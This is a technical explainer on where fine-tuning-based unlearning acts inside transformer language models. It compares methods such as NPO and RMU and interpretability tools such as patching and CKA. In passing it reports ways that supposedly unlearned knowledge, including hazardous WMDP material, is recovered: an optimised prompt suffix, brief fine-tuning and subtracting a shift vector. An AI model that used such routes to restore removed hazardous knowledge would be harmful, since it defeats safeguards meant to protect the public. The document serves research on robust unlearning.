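# Finding where unlearning acts inside transformer language models

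## What it means to say where unlearning acts

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. With large language models, the motive is usually privacy, copyright or safety. A person may ask a developer to delete their data, or a developer may not want a model to help anyone make a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data would achieve this, but it costs too much. Developers therefore take the finished model (the original model) and train it a little further on an objective that lowers its performance on the unwanted material, which produces the unlearned model. The unwanted material is called the forget set, and the data on which the model should perform as before is called the retain set. Where researchers can afford to make a retrained model, they use it as the standard for true forgetting.

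An unlearned model can pass every test of its answers and still contain the knowledge. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish removal, after which the weights no longer contain the knowledge, from suppression, after which the weights still contain it and only the output differs. They conclude that training on a reversed loss is meant to remove knowledge but in practice mostly suppresses it. Their evidence includes an experiment in which an optimised string of characters at the end of the prompt brought back 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In other experiments, a little fine-tuning on related but harmless text was enough to restore it. Because output tests alone cannot distinguish removal from suppression, researchers have begun to look inside the models for the parts that produce the forgetting.

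### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position a transformer, the standard design for such models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as a numerical code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two outputs, one from an attention component and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and adds both to the vector. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the step as

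xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Aₗ + Mₗ

where xₗ is the residual stream as it enters layer l, Aₗ is the attention output and Mₗ is the MLP output. The value of the stream at a given layer is also called a hidden state. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

The attention component has many heads that run in parallel, and Aₗ is the sum of their outputs. Each head weights earlier positions in the text by their relevance to the current one and copies information from those with high weights. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a head can carry information about the landmark forward to the last word, where the model has to predict "Rome" as the next word.

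The MLP works on one position at a time. Hong and colleagues, following earlier work, treat it as a memory made of keys and values. Its first matrix holds key vectors k₁ … kₙ and its second holds value vectors v₁ … vₙ. The MLP compares the incoming vector x with each key to get a coefficient, and its output is the sum of the value vectors weighted by those coefficients:

mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x),  Mₗ = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

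where f is a simple non-linear function. (The MLPs of the LLaMA models have three matrices, and there the first two together compute the coefficients.) Value vectors are weights, the same for every prompt. Coefficients are activations, which the model computes afresh each time. On this account the facts sit in the value vectors, each of which raises the logits of certain tokens, while the coefficients set how much of each fact reaches the output. Because a coefficient depends on x, it can change when nothing in its own MLP has changed, simply because an earlier layer now sends something different. The distinction matters because Hong and colleagues found that unlearning leaves the value vectors largely intact.

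### How the common methods train a model to forget

Two benchmarks supply most of the test material. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. TOFU makes it easier to study where unlearning acts because its authors are fictional. No pretraining data mentions them, so a researcher can make a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning on only the remaining authors. The hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests comes from pretraining, which takes too much compute to repeat for a comparison.

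The oldest objective, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards and raises the model's prediction loss on the forget set. That loss has no ceiling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the model's general performance soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. **Gradient difference** adds a counterweight, the ordinary loss on the retain set:

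L = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

The forgetting term still has no limit, so the balance remains delicate.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) supplies the limit. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on pairs of answers in which one is preferred and the other rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer, which is the one to forget. If p is the probability that the model in training assigns to that answer and p₀ the probability that the original model assigned to it, the loss is

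(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. Once p has fallen far below p₀ the loss is close to zero and so is its gradient, which means that training stops pushing on examples the model already fails. As β goes to zero the gradient becomes that of plain gradient ascent.

**SimNPO** drops the comparison with the original model, replacing the ratio p/p₀ with p alone and dividing the exponent by the length of the answer. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Simplicity Prevails*, arguing that p₀ is a poor guide to how much unlearning an example needs, and that NPO puts weight on examples that are already easy to forget while neglecting those the model has memorised well. On the TOFU task of forgetting 10 authors, they scored each method with a statistical test in which 1 means that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from the retrained one. SimNPO scored 0.99, NPO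 scored 0.79, and gradient difference scored below 0.00000001.

Another approach is to train the model to answer the forget-set questions with "I don't know". Maini and colleagues used a hundred phrasings of that reply and combined them with ordinary training on the retain set. The loss in this version has no term for the old answer. DPO can also teach this reply, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one.

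**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, works on hidden states and leaves the output out of the loss. They choose a layer l, draw one random vector u and keep it fixed, and train so that at layer l

- on forget-set text, the hidden state of every token moves towards c·u, where c is a constant that is usually large;
- on retain-set text, the hidden state stays close to that of the original model.

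Training updates only the weights of layers l−2, l−1 and l. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by one percentage point. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the inflated hidden states. They also concede that a method which alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". NPO and RMU are still used as baselines, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which compares its method with both on WMDP.

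### Three questions about location

RMU is a good case for seeing how loosely people use the word "where". Everyone knows which weights it changed, since the experimenter picked the layers. That choice does not reveal where the original model kept its knowledge of viruses, nor which of the changes in those three layers actually stop the model from answering. Someone who asks where unlearning acts may mean any of three things:

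- **Storage.** Which parameters of the original model hold the knowledge? The answer was fixed before unlearning began.
- **Weight change.** Which parameters differ between the original and the unlearned model, and by how much? Subtracting one set of weights from the other answers this completely.
- **Effect.** Which of those differences produce the forgetting? No amount of subtraction answers this, because a large difference may do nothing and a small one may do everything.

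A small invented model shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose it has learned that Ilse Varga, a fictional novelist, was born in Trieste. Given "Ilse Varga was born in", an attention head in layer 4 copies her identity to the last position by adding 3 units along a certain direction. A key vector in the layer-9 MLP matches that direction, so its coefficient is 3. The corresponding value vector adds 2 points to the logit of "Trieste" per unit of coefficient, for a total of 6. The rest of the model adds 4 points to the logit of "Vienna", a reasonable guess based on her name. The model outputs "Trieste" because its logit is higher.

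Unlearning now adjusts the layer-4 head slightly, so that the head adds 1 unit instead of 3. It changes the layer-12 MLP ten times as much, but only in key and value vectors that this prompt never activates. The coefficient in layer 9 falls to 1, "Trieste" gets 2 points, and the model answers "Vienna".

The model stores the birthplace in layer 9, where no weights changed. The weights changed most in layer 12, but the forgetting comes from layer 4. The table shows the results of swapping parts between the two models.

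| Model | Layer-9 coefficient | Points for "Trieste" | Points for "Vienna" | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3 | 6 | 4 | Trieste |
| Unlearned | 1 | 2 | 4 | Vienna |
| Unlearned, with the original layer-4 head | 3 | 6 | 4 | Trieste |
| Unlearned, with the original layer-12 MLP | 1 | 2 | 4 | Vienna |
| Unlearned, with the layer-9 coefficient set to its original value | 3 | 6 | 4 | Trieste |
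| Original, with the changed layer-4 head | 1 | 2 | 4 | Vienna |

### Observing and intervening

Observational evidence comes from measuring the two models without changing them. A researcher can compare their weights, compare their hidden states on the same text, or train a probe, a small classifier, to recover a fact from a hidden state. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes probing as correlational, and the other two methods are too. In the Varga model, comparing weights would rank layer 12 first. Comparing hidden states would do better, since the two models first diverge at layer 4, but the difference carries into every later layer, and the largest gap could be at any of them.

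Causal evidence requires changing something inside a model and recording what happens to its output. Such evidence is scarce. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) reviewed six earlier studies of the internals of unlearned models. By their count, only one, by Hong and colleagues, tested causally whether the knowledge remained. Two others used causal methods to find the relevant parts of the model but relied on observation to judge what was left in them. The other three used only observation.

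**The logit lens** is the most common observational tool after plain comparison. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the technique to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020, and explains the result as what the model would predict if no later layer added anything to the stream. If "Trieste" scores high at layer 9 of an unlearned model and low at the final layer, the answer was present at layer 9 and later layers overrode it. A low score at layer 9 is harder to interpret, because a middle layer may encode the answer in a form that the output matrix does not decode. The tuned lens, a refinement, trains a correction for each layer to reduce this problem. Neither version shows whether later layers use what the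 lens finds.

In **activation patching**, a researcher runs a model and saves an internal activation, then overwrites the same activation in a second run with the saved one and lets that run continue. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual form, which uses one model and two prompts. "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ only in the landmark, so patching between them tests the parts of the model that deal with landmarks and not those that deal with, say, English grammar. Studies of unlearning mostly use one prompt and two models instead, so that the runs differ only in what unlearning changed.

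**Parameter restoration** copies the original weights of some part of the model back into the unlearned model, which then runs normally. It is easy to confuse with patching, but the two can give different results. A restored part still receives its input from the unlearned layers before it, whereas a patched activation was computed by the original layers up to that point. In the Varga model, restoring all the weights of layer 9 does nothing because unlearning never changed them, but patching the layer-9 coefficient brings the answer back. The effect of unlearning passes through that coefficient, but the changed weights are five layers earlier.

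**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. It needs only one model, and it tests whether the component matters, not whether the change to it matters. In the Varga model, ablating the layer-4 head of the original would destroy the answer even if unlearning had never changed that head. Ablation is more informative on the unlearned model. If removing a component there brings the knowledge back, the component was suppressing it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average to zero because zero has no special meaning in a network, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zeroing puts a model in a state that never occurred in training.

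### Necessity and sufficiency

Swapping parts between an original and an unlearned model can go in two directions, and each supports a different claim.

A change is *necessary* for the forgetting if putting the original part back into the unlearned model restores the knowledge. A change is *sufficient* if inserting the changed part into the original model is enough to produce the forgetting. The change to Varga's layer-4 head passes both tests, as the third and last rows of the table show. The change to layer 12 fails the first test and would fail the second.

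Papers on patching use "necessary" and "sufficient" the other way round. For the first test, Heimersheim and Nanda would say that the original activation is "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. Their term describes the activation that is put back, while the terms here describe the change that unlearning made. If putting the original part back is enough to restore the answer, then the change to that part was necessary for losing it.

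A change can be sufficient for forgetting without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates, and a variant of the Varga model shows the first case. Suppose unlearning also wipes the layer-9 value vector, so that it adds nothing. Restoring the head alone now gives a coefficient of 3 but no points for "Trieste". Restoring the value vector alone gives 2 points, still short of Vienna's 4. Each change is sufficient for the forgetting, but neither is necessary, because the other causes it anyway. A researcher who restored one part at a time would never recover the answer "Trieste" and might conclude that the knowledge was gone, even though restoring both parts together brings it back.

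Redundant routes produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the original model had two heads that each added 3 units, for a coefficient of 6 and 12 points for "Trieste", and unlearning cut each head to half a unit. Restoring either head raises the coefficient to 3.5 and "Trieste" to 7 points, so both changes are necessary. Inserting one changed head into the original model also gives 7 points, and the model keeps its answer, so neither change is sufficient. Real models have redundant routes. Heimersheim and Nanda report work in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of disabling one component. Such compensation makes any single component look less important than it is.

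Results from real models also come as fractions, and a high fraction can be trivial. Restoring every layer returns the original model. Patching the entire residual stream after the last layer copies the original model's answer without showing where unlearning acts. A recovery score therefore means little without knowing how much was restored and whether restoring an unrelated part of the same size would have worked as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends such controls. It counts the evidence as strong only when several kinds of intervention agree and the effect carries over to prompts that weren't used to find it.

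## Comparing hidden states before and after unlearning

The least compute-intensive way to look for where unlearning acts is to run the original and unlearned models on the same text, save the hidden state after every layer, and measure how similar the two models' states are at each layer. This takes one run of each model and no further training, and it produces a curve of similarity over depth. If the states match through layer 18 and differ afterward, this suggests that unlearning acts at layer 19, but does not prove it.

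### What the similarity scores measure

Most such curves use cosine similarity. If h is a hidden state of the original model and h′ is the hidden state of the unlearned model at the same layer and token position, then

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers usually average it over many prompts. Because the formula divides by both lengths, it ignores any change in length.

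Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of hidden states instead of two single ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks that had been through separate training runs, where neuron 5 of one network has no reason to match neuron 5 of the other. Put the original model's hidden states for n prompts into the rows of a matrix X, put the unlearned model's into Y, and subtract from each column its average. Then

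CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each model, fill an n-by-n table with the dot products between every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It is high when prompts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Rotating or uniformly scaling all the hidden states leaves it unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every one of them, because the centring step subtracts it again.

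To illustrate the differences, suppose four prompts have the two-dimensional hidden states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the original model.

| What unlearning does to all four states | Average cosine | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplies them by 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotates them by a quarter turn | 0 | 1 |
| Adds (10, 0) to each | 0.05 | 1 |
| Multiplies only the first coordinate by 10 | 1 | 0.71 |

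Any of these changes can leave the model's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the inputs change from X to XA for some invertible matrix A, then replacing W with A⁻¹W gives exactly the same result. They still decided against a score that is unaffected by every such A, because it generally comes out the same for any two models once the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are prompts. Language models easily meet this condition, since each hidden state has thousands of coordinates and the forget set sometimes has only 40 questions.

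### A late drop in five languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the TOFU questions into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the 200 fictional authors, usually in one language at a time, and then trained the models to forget two of them. They mainly used DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer. Judging by the models' answers, the unlearning worked. In the Qwen model fine-tuned and unlearned in English, the score for correct answers to English forget-set questions fell from 93 to 3 out of 100.

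Xiang and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each forget-set question in Qwen2.5-7B and computed the cosine similarity between its values before and after unlearning. The questions were in the language in which the model had learned the facts. Similarity stayed very high for the first two thirds of the layers and then fell sharply, though for Chinese it dipped somewhat more in the earlier layers than for other languages. They also compared questions with their translations inside the same model and found that unlearning barely changed the alignment between languages until the later layers. They conclude that unlearning mainly changes the layers that turn content into words, and that the knowledge itself may survive.

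The late drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because almost any successful unlearning would produce it. The hidden state after the final layer, at the end of the question, determines the first word of the answer. The original model starts its answer with a sentence about the author and the unlearned model starts with a refusal, so their hidden states must differ by the final layer, wherever the difference arose.

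The flat stretch before the drop is more informative, but it has problems too. A change at the position of the author's name would not show up at the last token until an attention head copied it there. Cosine similarity also has little room to fall, because transformer hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. Xiang and colleagues found high similarity even between unrelated questions. They therefore interpret only the relative trends, and in a footnote they disclaim strong causal claims about what the model retrieves. In their appendix, however, they make a stronger claim, calling the same pattern "mechanistic evidence" that unlearning acts near the output.

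Another measurement of the same hidden states gives a different picture of where they change. Xiang and colleagues also scaled every state to length 1, averaged the states over all forget-set questions in each model, and measured the distance between the two averages. For most languages, this distance was roughly constant from the early layers to the last. The distance between the two models' states for the same question, however, grew towards the output. They explain this by splitting the change at each layer into a shift shared by all questions and a remainder specific to each question. On this reading, the shared shift is present almost from the start and only the remainder appears late.

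They then tested the shared shift by subtracting it from the unlearned model's hidden states while the model ran. They estimated the shift from a model that had unlearned other authors, so that it could not carry the missing answers. Subtracting it in the middle and later layers recovered about half of the lost English score in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma, while random vectors of the same length recovered much less. A shift estimated from English questions also brought back answers in the other languages. This is better evidence than any similarity curve that the facts were still in the weights, but it is weaker evidence of where unlearning acts. For English, the vector they subtracted from Qwen was half as long as the hidden state, and a difference of that size would normally pull the cosine below 0.9. The intervention in the middle layers was therefore probably much larger than the change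 unlearning had made there. Later layers clearly respond to this direction, but it is unclear whether the small shift actually present in the middle layers was enough to cause the forgetting.

A shift common to all languages would also help explain why unlearning in one language can lower a model's score in another. A Qwen model that had learned about the authors in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and only 11 in English. Unlearning with the English questions still cut its Turkish score by 55 points. If unlearning had affected only the model's ability to produce English, its Turkish score should have changed little.

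### RMU, where the designers chose the layer

RMU is a useful check on the method because where it acts is known in advance. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the loss applies to the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8. Training updates only the second matrix of each MLP, which holds the value vectors, in layers 5 to 7.

On hazardous prompts, the original and unlearned models' hidden states at the last token diverge where RMU is designed to change them. At the input to layer 8, their cosine similarity drops steeply and the length of the unlearned model's hidden state jumps. Both effects follow from the long random vector in RMU's loss. Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each component reads it. If one meaningless vector accounts for most of that length, rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream, including whatever the model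 had worked out about the question. Stopping the model from writing along that vector's direction makes its text coherent again and restores part of the lost knowledge, so the added vector explains only part of RMU's effect.

Cosine similarity captures the change in a hidden state's direction but not the growth in its length, so it helps to plot the length as well. CKA could miss most of the effect if a researcher computed it on hazardous prompts alone, because the hidden states for these prompts all gain nearly the same vector, and centring removes it.

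RMU also shows how later layers inherit differences from earlier ones. From layer 8 onwards, its weights are identical to the original model's, so all of the difference in the hidden states there comes from the three trained layers. NPO and gradient ascent normally update the whole model, so the same curve would not show how much of the difference at layer 20 came from changes to layer 20 itself. Even for RMU, the curve does not show how much each of layers 5, 6 and 7 contributed. Measuring that requires exchanging layers between the original and unlearned models.

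### Reversible and irreversible drift

Hidden states might still indicate whether the forgetting will last. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) call forgetting reversible if brief further training, on no more data than the forget set contains, restores performance on the forget set to about its original level, and irreversible if a large gap remains. Separately, they call forgetting catastrophic if performance on the retain set also collapses.

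They computed CKA at every layer and added several measures of their own choosing. Three of these rest on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the leading direction in the original model and the leading direction in the changed one. PCA shift records how far the average hidden state has moved along the original model's top two directions. Averaging that movement over all L layers gives a single number, the mean PCA distance:

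D = (1/L) · Σᵢ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the movements along the two directions at layer i. The remaining measure, Fisher information, belongs to weights and not to hidden states. For each weight it averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct output, which estimates how strongly the predictions depend on that weight.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues applied a series of 100 unlearning requests for arXiv abstracts and GitHub code to Yi-6B, using gradient ascent at three learning rates (which set the size of each training step). They then briefly retrained the model on the forget set, where its accuracy before unlearning had been 78.9%.

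| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | under 0.1% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy had collapsed in both models in the last two rows, but one recovered completely after relearning and the other hardly at all. The PCA distance distinguished them before any relearning. The CKA results were consistent with this. At the highest learning rate, CKA fell close to zero in most layers and stayed there. After a single request at a low learning rate, it remained near 1 throughout the network, and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy.

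Xu and colleagues found that accuracy can recover without training on the forgotten documents, which partly answers the objection that training on the forget set simply teaches the material again. In a similar run that drove accuracy to zero, further training on the same amount of retain-set data brought it back to 75.9%, and training on unrelated text brought it back to 65.7%. Some of the recovery must be general skill at predicting abstracts and code, which the collapse had also destroyed, but nobody can say how much without a retrained model for comparison.

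The distance also predicts recovery less reliably when the unlearning method varies. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a low learning rate produced a distance of 1.79, and accuracy returned to 73.2% after relearning. NPO at a high learning rate produced a smaller distance, 1.26, but accuracy returned only to 43.6%. Because D averages over layers, it discards the information needed to locate where unlearning acts. The layer-by-layer plots keep that information, but they mostly distinguish mild damage from damage throughout the network.

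Xu and colleagues do offer an account of location for the mild cases. For a small change δ to the weights θ,

log p(y | x; θ + δ) ≈ log p(y | x; θ) + ∇log p(y | x; θ) · δ

where p is the probability of output y for input x, and ∇log p is the gradient with respect to the weights. Weights in the last layers act on the logits almost directly, so a small δ there can make the right answer very unlikely while the hidden states before it stay as they were. Relearning then has little to repair. At higher learning rates, or after many requests, the picture changes. If every layer's weights Wᵢ become Wᵢ + Eᵢ, the change in the output contains terms with a single Eᵢ and terms that multiply the changes in two or more layers. The products are negligible while the changes are small, but they can build up into damage that a short round of training can't undo.

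This is a sound explanation of how a small change in the late layers could be enough, but it doesn't show where the change occurred. The derivation uses a plain stack of layers without attention or a residual stream, and the experiments varied the learning rate and the number of requests, not the layers that received the update. Measuring the weight changes in each layer would show whether they cluster near the output, but not how much they matter.

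### Why a divergence need not be a cause

An extension of the earlier Varga model shows how badly a similarity curve can mislead. Suppose the residual stream at the last position has a length of about 100. The layer-4 head no longer adds its 2 units, which causes all of the forgetting but lowers the cosine similarity after layer 4 only to 0.9998. Now suppose the altered value vectors in layer 12 do fire on this prompt and add 50 units in a direction that affects no logit. The cosine similarity after layer 12 falls to about 0.89. Anyone reading the curve would pick layer 12, but restoring its original weights would leave the answer at "Vienna".

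Comparing what each layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the stream itself, stops differences from earlier layers from accumulating in later layers' scores. But a layer whose weights unlearning didn't change can still add something different. In the Varga model, the contribution of the layer-9 MLP shrinks by two thirds even though unlearning didn't change its weights.

A large gap between hidden states can also come from a change of coordinates. If unlearning rotated the hidden states at layer 10 and adjusted the weights of the later layers to match, the cosine similarity would be low but the model's answers would not change. Such a rotation is probably rare after a short round of training, because none of the usual unlearning losses rewards it. CKA is unaffected by such a rotation, but it also ignores shared shifts like the one RMU adds. Only a comparison with a retrained model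 can show how well CKA works as a test of erasure.

Hidden states do support one firm conclusion. If the original and unlearned models have exactly the same hidden states at every token position after some layer, nothing before that point contributes to the forgetting on that prompt. For RMU, this rules out the layers before layer 5, which it does not train. When a method updates every layer, the states are never exactly equal, and we need an intervention to find out whether a small early difference matters.

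## Restoring one type of component at a time

In October 2024, Hong and colleagues ran one of the first causal experiments on unlearned language models. They restored one type of component at a time (MLP coefficients, value vectors or attention outputs) and left the other two unchanged.

### The experiment

The experiments used two 32-layer models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and ten well-known concepts per model, including Harry Potter for LLaMA and diabetes for OLMo. Both models had learned about these concepts in pretraining, so the unlearning data had to resemble the pretraining data. It consisted of 6,000 passages per concept, taken from OLMo's own training corpus or from an open imitation of LLaMA's. The models were then trained to forget each concept, using either DPO or a version of gradient difference that keeps the output on other text close to the original model's, and the results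 were averaged.

Each restoration covered five consecutive layers, and the procedure was repeated at every depth. The coefficients and attention outputs were restored with activation patching, and the value vectors with parameter restoration.

### The Knowledge Recovery Score

To measure how much came back, Hong and colleagues defined the Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS):

KRS = 1 − E(restored) / E(unlearned)

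where E is the mean squared difference between a model's logits and those of the original model. They averaged it over the next 30 tokens and ten questions about each concept. A score of 0 means that the restoration achieved nothing, and 1 means that the logits match the original model's exactly. The score is negative if the restoration makes the match worse.

In the first version of the Varga model, the original model gives "Trieste" 6 points and "Vienna" 4, and the unlearned model gives them 2 and 4. If the vocabulary has only these two tokens, E(unlearned) is (4² + 0²)/2 = 8. Suppose restoring some component raises "Trieste" to 5. Then E(restored) is (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5, the KRS is 1 − 0.5/8 ≈ 0.94, and the model answers "Trieste" again.

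Squaring the differences makes partial recoveries look larger than they are. A restoration that raises the "Trieste" logit only to 3.8 closes 45% of the gap and scores 0.70, but the model still answers "Vienna". If every logit moves a fraction f of the way back, the KRS is 1 − (1 − f)², so a KRS of 0.8 means about 55% of the gap has closed, and 0.9 means about 68%.

The score also gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, even those unrelated to the answer. Suppose unlearning also cut the logit of "Paris" from 1 to −9. Restoring only "Paris" would score 0.86, even with "Trieste" still at 2. Something similar probably happens in real models, since Hong and colleagues found that the more thoroughly a model's answers about the target concept changed, the more its answers about unrelated concepts changed too. The score may therefore partly measure the return of the model's usual way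 of writing. Computing it on unrelated questions would show how large that part is, but Hong and colleagues report it only for questions about the forgotten concepts.

### What came back

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with the KRS staying below 0.001 in both models whichever layers were restored. Restoring attention outputs from the middle layers onwards raised the KRS above 0.3, with a peak above 0.4. With MLP coefficients, recovery became noticeable from about layer 20 and strong from about layer 29. Restoring the coefficients of just the last two or three layers was enough for a KRS of 0.8 or more. Restoring coefficients and attention outputs together gave a peak KRS above 0.9.

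Restoring an attention output changes the residual stream that later MLPs take as input, so it can also repair their coefficients. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version in which they restored one type of component while holding the other two at their unlearned values in the same layer and all later ones.

| Restored in the unlearned model | Best KRS, other types free to respond | Best KRS, other types held fixed |
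| --- | --- | --- |
| Value vectors | under 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | over 0.4 | about 0.08 (LLaMA), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP coefficients | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |

Most of attention's effect had evidently passed through later coefficients. Hong and colleagues concluded that the coefficients in the last layers are mainly responsible for the forgetting. They suggest that fine-tuning changes these coefficients because this adapts the model faster than rewriting the stored facts would.

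Using five-layer windows may distort the shape of the curves. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the effect of patching neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL with the sum of their separate effects. Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak in the middle of the model, while patching several together gave a much sharper one. The rise from layer 20 therefore does not show that layer 20 in particular is responsible. This is less of a concern for the 0.8 near the output, since two or three layers were enough to produce it.

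### Why late coefficients would score well anyway

A more serious problem is that the last layers' activations already carry much of the answer. By layer 29, the original model has retrieved the fact and moved it to the position where it will produce the next word. Patching in coefficients from the last layers could therefore restore the answer even if unlearning had acted in much earlier layers.

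Adding one more MLP to the Varga model shows this. Suppose the new MLP, in layer 31, has a key vector matching "Trieste", its coefficient is half the points "Trieste" has received so far, and its value vector adds 1 point per unit of the coefficient. In the original model, "Trieste" has 6 points before layer 31, so the coefficient is 3 and the total is 9. The layer-4 attention head is still the only cause of the lower score in the unlearned model, where "Trieste" has 2 points before layer 31, the coefficient is 1, and the total is 3, which loses to Vienna's 4.

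| Restored in the unlearned model | Points for "Trieste" | KRS | KRS with the other types held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value vectors of any layer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the layer-4 head | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer-31 coefficient | 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The stricter version gives the wrong result. It holds the coefficients of layers 9 and 31 at their unlearned values, so the repaired head cannot affect the answer and scores 0. The layer-31 coefficient scores 0.56 and brings back "Trieste", although unlearning changed no weights in that layer. The results from LLaMA and OLMo follow the same pattern. Restoring value vectors recovers nothing, restoring attention alone recovers little, and restoring late coefficients recovers a lot. Hong and colleagues treat the drop in the attention score as further evidence that the coefficients are primary, but the same drop would occur if the changed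 attention were the cause and the coefficients only passed on its effect.

The less strict version provides some evidence against a single early cause. In the Varga model, restoring the layer-4 head gives a perfect score. But in LLaMA and OLMo, restoring coefficients or attention outputs in the early layers recovered little, so one short run of early layers is unlikely to account for the forgetting in those models on its own.

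A loss spread evenly over the whole model would still fit the results. Suppose that each of 32 layers in the unlearned model passes on only 95% of the signal for the right answer, so that 19% is left at the end. If the full signal is restored after layer 5, the remaining 27 layers reduce it to 25%. If it is restored after layer 29, only three layers remain, and 86% reaches the output. Recovery rises steeply as the point of restoration moves towards the output, even though every layer removes the same fraction of the signal.

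Hong and colleagues restored weights only for the value vectors, so their results don't show whether the coefficients in the last three layers differ because of the weights in those layers or because of the input those layers receive. Restoring the matrices that compute these coefficients, while the unlearned model supplies their input, could separate the two possibilities. If the model then produced the forgotten answer, the change in those layers would have been necessary for the forgetting. Later studies have come closer to this experiment by restoring all the weights in whole blocks of layers.

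### Restoring weights and restoring activations

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of restoration directly, but for instruction tuning rather than unlearning. They used pairs of Llama models, one pretrained and the other trained further to follow instructions. Then they copied single components of the instruction-tuned model into the pretrained one, either as weights or as activations on the same input. They scored each copy by how far it moved a hidden state in the middle or later layers towards a direction associated with obeying the instruction.

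On a task where the model had to write entirely in capitals, copying activations ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while copying weights mainly picked out MLP neurons in the early layers (a neuron here is one key vector together with its value vector). The two rankings had little overlap. Ablating a few of the top heads badly damaged the instruction-tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads in the other model recovered little. Sun and colleagues interpret the heads as places where a signal from earlier layers comes together. When they traced the input of the top 20 heads backwards, on average about 35% of the neurons they reached were ones that copying weights had also picked out.

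If unlearning works like instruction tuning in this respect, we would expect changes in earlier layers to produce high scores for late activations. But nobody has shown that it does, and unlearning removes a behaviour, whereas instruction tuning adds one.

Another result from Sun and colleagues favours Hong and colleagues' account. Sun and colleagues ranked the neurons again using only some of each neuron's weights. The weights that compute coefficients were enough to reproduce much of the full ranking, while the value vectors alone did much worse. Here, too, fine-tuning seems to have worked mainly by changing when neurons fire and how strongly. This evidence comes from exchanging weights, so the objection about late activations doesn't apply to it.

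### Whether the value vectors are intact

The same objection doesn't apply to the value-vector result, because that experiment also restored weights. The result shows only that, in these models, no five-layer run of changes to the value vectors was necessary for the forgetting. It doesn't prove that the vectors still hold the facts. If unlearning had erased a vector and also cut its coefficient to zero, restoring only the vector would also have scored 0.

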